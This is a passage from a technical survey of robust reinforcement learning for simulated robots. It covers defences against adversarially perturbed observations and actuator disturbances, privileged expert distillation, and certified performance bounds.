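### Penalising abrupt changes of action

The coin-tossing policy loses nothing to the adversary because it acts the same way whatever it sees. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version of this:

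loss ≤ C × max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

Here D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for the true state and for the false one. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects a mistake in the original constant, giving C = 2R_max / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C is 20,000, while the return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore uninformative once D exceeds 0.005. It is mainly useful for choosing what to penalise in training.

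The robots' policies draw each command from a bell curve centred on the network's output μ(s). If every motor has the same spread σ, the penalty is

½ Σₛ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖² / σ²

The sum covers the states visited in training. Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the usual objective, so the network learns to give similar commands for similar readings. The worst ŝ is hard to find because ordinary gradient methods can't start from the true state, where the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues tried adding random noise to the search and, as an alternative, computing an upper limit on how far the output can move.

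With the noisy search, the scores under the worst attack rose to 1,403 for Hopper, 2,468 for Walker2d and 6,074 for Humanoid. The penalty did not reduce the scores on exact readings, and Humanoid's rose from 5,271 to 6,624.

Attacking the robot while it learns is a more obvious approach, but when Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps, Hopper scored only 174 even on exact readings. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this kind of training is difficult because errors compound over a run. A strong attack can therefore make the task impossible and leave the robot nothing to learn from, while a weak attack teaches it little.

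### Stronger attackers

The score under attack depends on how strong the attacks are. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which is possible because finding the strongest attacker is an MDP. It then alternated between training the robot and training the attacker. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the earlier defences were not robust enough against stronger attacks like these.

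Andam and colleagues tested eight training methods on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), but not Humanoid. They used 2,328 trained attackers for each combination of method and robot. The table compares the 2020 penalty with whichever of their three new methods did best on each robot.

| Robot and largest error | 2020 penalty, exact readings | 2020 penalty, worst attack | Best new method, exact readings | Best new method, worst attack |
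|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 6,129 | 401 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

Training with the 2020 penalty gave a score of 401 on Walker2d, compared with 2,468 in the original tests. The two scores come from different trained networks, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

The new methods treat robustness as a constraint. They maximise the normal return while trying to keep the estimated loss under attack below a limit, such as 20% of that return. The weight λ on the penalty rises when the estimated loss C exceeds the limit Δ, and falls otherwise:

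λ ← max(0, λ + step × (C − Δ))

This saves the designer from guessing a fixed weight, but the designer still has to choose the limit, and a stricter limit is not always better. Under one type of attack on HalfCheetah, one of the new methods scored 888 with a limit of 10% and 4,680 with a limit of 20%.

Much of the improvement came from combining older ideas. A 2022 method called WocaR-RL estimates how good each action would be under attack and favours actions that remain good. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL alone scored 185 under the worst attack. Adding the 2020 penalty raised the score to 4,444, close to the best new method's 4,644. Andam and colleagues prove that the loss under attack is at most a term like WocaR-RL's plus a multiple of the 2020 penalty. This helps explain why the two work well together.

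The scores in the table probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are. For each method and robot, Andam and colleagues reported only the network that did best under attack. They also used the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a robot could fall over in a fifth of its runs without lowering its score. The best network on Walker2d had a standard deviation of 1,333 to 2,002 points, depending on the type of attack, so some runs probably went badly. A fuller test would take a lot of computing time, since the 2,328 attackers for a single network took about 1,382 processor-hours.

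### When the motors do something else

Actuators can fail in a similar way. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, propose two models, each with an adversary whose strength is a number α between 0 and 1. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s)

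Here π is the agent's policy and π̄ the adversary's. In the second, every action is a blend of the agent's choice b and the adversary's choice b̄:

a = (1 − α) b + α b̄

Tessler and colleagues compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier-than-expected robot. The first is a special case of worst-case planning over a known uncertainty set, which α determines.

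The best policy can differ between the two models. Suppose a robot has to step around an obstacle straight ahead. Its action runs from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right), and its reward is the size of the resulting step. With α = 0.1, a robot that always steps right earns 0.9 on average under the first model, because the adversary makes it stand still one time in ten. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between left and right earns the same. Under the second model, if the robot always steps right, the adversary always pushes left, and the reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A robot that tosses a coin earns 0.8 when the push opposes it and 1.0 when the push helps, or 0.9 on average, provided the adversary can't see the coin. Tessler and colleagues prove that the first model always has an optimal policy without randomness, while the second may not.

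Worst-case disturbances also add up faster than random ones, which mostly cancel out. If each action moves a robot sideways by up to one unit, blending in 10% of a random action shifts it by about 0.6 units over 100 steps, while an adversary that uses the same 10% to push in one direction shifts it by 10 units.

Tessler and colleagues trained each robot against a worst-case adversary but tested it with random replacement actions and changed body weights. In most of the MuJoCo tasks, robots trained under either model coped better with these disturbances than ordinarily trained robots, and also performed better without them. These results show that training against an adversary can help with milder disturbances, but they don't show how the robots would perform against an adversary.

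The first model was also easier to use. On Hopper, it worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, whereas small changes to the settings could greatly change the second model's results. It did worse than ordinary training on a pole-balancing task. Tessler and colleagues suggest this was because they had tuned the settings on Hopper, or because an adversary of that strength made the pole impossible to balance. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) independently tested the first model and found that it lacked robustness.

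### Learning from an expert that knows the state

A simulator gives engineers access to the exact state during training, even if the finished robot will have only a camera. In privileged expert distillation, they train an expert on the exact state, then train a student to choose the expert's actions from sensor readings alone. The expert is available throughout training, so an algorithm called DAgger can use it to provide the correct actions for situations the student reaches through its own mistakes. Behaviour cloning, a simpler method, only copies a fixed set of recordings of the expert.

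Distillation fails when the student must gather information that the expert already has. In the Tiger problem, for example, an expert that can see the tiger has no reason to listen for it, so a student that imitates this expert would never learn to listen.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, consider tasks where this is less of a problem because the sensor usually reveals the state. In their theoretical model, each observation x identifies the state s with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise can be anything:

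Z(x | s) = (1 − δ) Z₀(x | s) + δ E(x | s)

The student sees the last L observations and the actions between them. If movement is deterministic, the student's expected loss compared with the expert is at most

O(δ) + 2H√S (8δ)^(L/2)

where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks as L grows, provided δ is below 1/8. The first comes from the earliest steps, when the student has seen too little to correct a bad observation.

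Suppose 5% of camera frames are blank, independently of each other. If movement is deterministic, one good frame is enough, because the student can work out where its actions have taken it since. A student that remembers three frames loses track of its state only when all three are blank, which happens once in 8,000 steps. If each new state is instead random and independent of the previous one, old frames are useless, and the student loses track in 5% of steps however many frames it remembers. Song and colleagues prove that in this case, the gap between the student's behaviour and the expert's grows in proportion to δH until it reaches a constant level, and a longer memory does not reduce the gap.

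Ordinary reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it looks for the best action given what the robot can see, instead of imitating an expert that sees more. Suppose a blurred image leaves two states equally likely, and the expert would pass an obstacle on the left in one and on the right in the other. A student that minimises squared error, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues, learns the average of the two actions and goes straight ahead. A robot that learned from its own rewards would learn that going straight ahead causes a collision.

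The bound for deterministic movement is loose. With δ = 0.05, 100 states and 100 steps, the second term falls below 1 only when the student's memory holds at least 17 observations, and the experiments normally used three.

Song and colleagues tested a walker, a dog and a humanoid, all controlled from camera images. Some parts of the state are hard to see in these images. A network trained to predict the humanoid's state from recent frames estimated the left elbow's angle almost perfectly, but predicted the left ankle's speed little better than guessing the average. Even so, when the motors worked exactly as commanded, DAgger achieved the best results on all three robots and learned faster than reinforcement learning from images. Behaviour cloning was competitive only on the walker.

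Song and colleagues then added random noise to every motor command of the dog and the humanoid. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger, and it outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels. More frames did not help DAgger but sometimes helped reinforcement learning. These results fit the theory. Their estimate of how much information a robot loses by remembering only a few frames fits less neatly, because the loss was largest for the dog, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible score on that robot.

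They also found that the best expert for the real task may not be the best teacher. When the motor noise was 0.2, students learned more from experts trained with noise above 0.2. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the motors had no noise. A likely reason is that an expert used to unreliable motors avoids actions that have to be exact, so it acts similarly in similar states. Confusing two of those states then does the student less harm. The smoothness penalty protects a robot from false readings in the same way.

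### Scores under attack and proven bounds

A policy's score under an attack is an upper limit on its worst-case score, because a better attack might lower the score further. A certified bound is a lower limit, so no permitted attack can push the score below it.

Certifying single actions is easier than certifying a whole run. Training a network with the 2020 penalty and computed upper limits on its output can guarantee that no small change to an image changes the chosen action. In the video game Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified every action, so the full score of 21 was guaranteed too. An ordinary network's score fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, when each pixel could change by 1/255 of its range. In another game, Road Runner, only 47.5% of the penalised network's actions had the guarantee. If even one action might change, the robot may reach states that the analysis did not cover.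 Zhang and colleagues concluded that certifying a score was infeasible for most tasks.

Randomised smoothing avoids following every possible run. The designer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy uses it. A small false shift is then hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can't change the probability of a good run very much. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) gives a formula for this. If a run scores at least r with probability p, and scores are never negative, the average score stays above a chosen level ξ for any attack with a total size of at most

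σ [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(ξ / r)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 99% of runs score at least 400, the average stays above 300 for attacks of up to 1.65σ. The designer estimates p from a sample of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

*CROP* (2021) certified actions and total rewards on two Atari games, a driving task and the pole-balancing task CartPole, and found that its bounds were often close to the scores under real attacks. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended the approach to a measure that also penalises variable results. Training a policy to be somewhat cautious generally raised its certified bound, but too much caution lowered it. Their derivation assumes that the attack affects only the first reading of a run.

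None of these certificates is for a walking robot, which may be because they would require too much noise. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of its squared errors over the whole run. If each of Walker2d's 17 readings can be wrong by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps, the total is 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5. For a limit of 1.65σ to cover that, σ would have to be about 4. The readings normally vary by about 1, so the noise would hide almost all the information in them.
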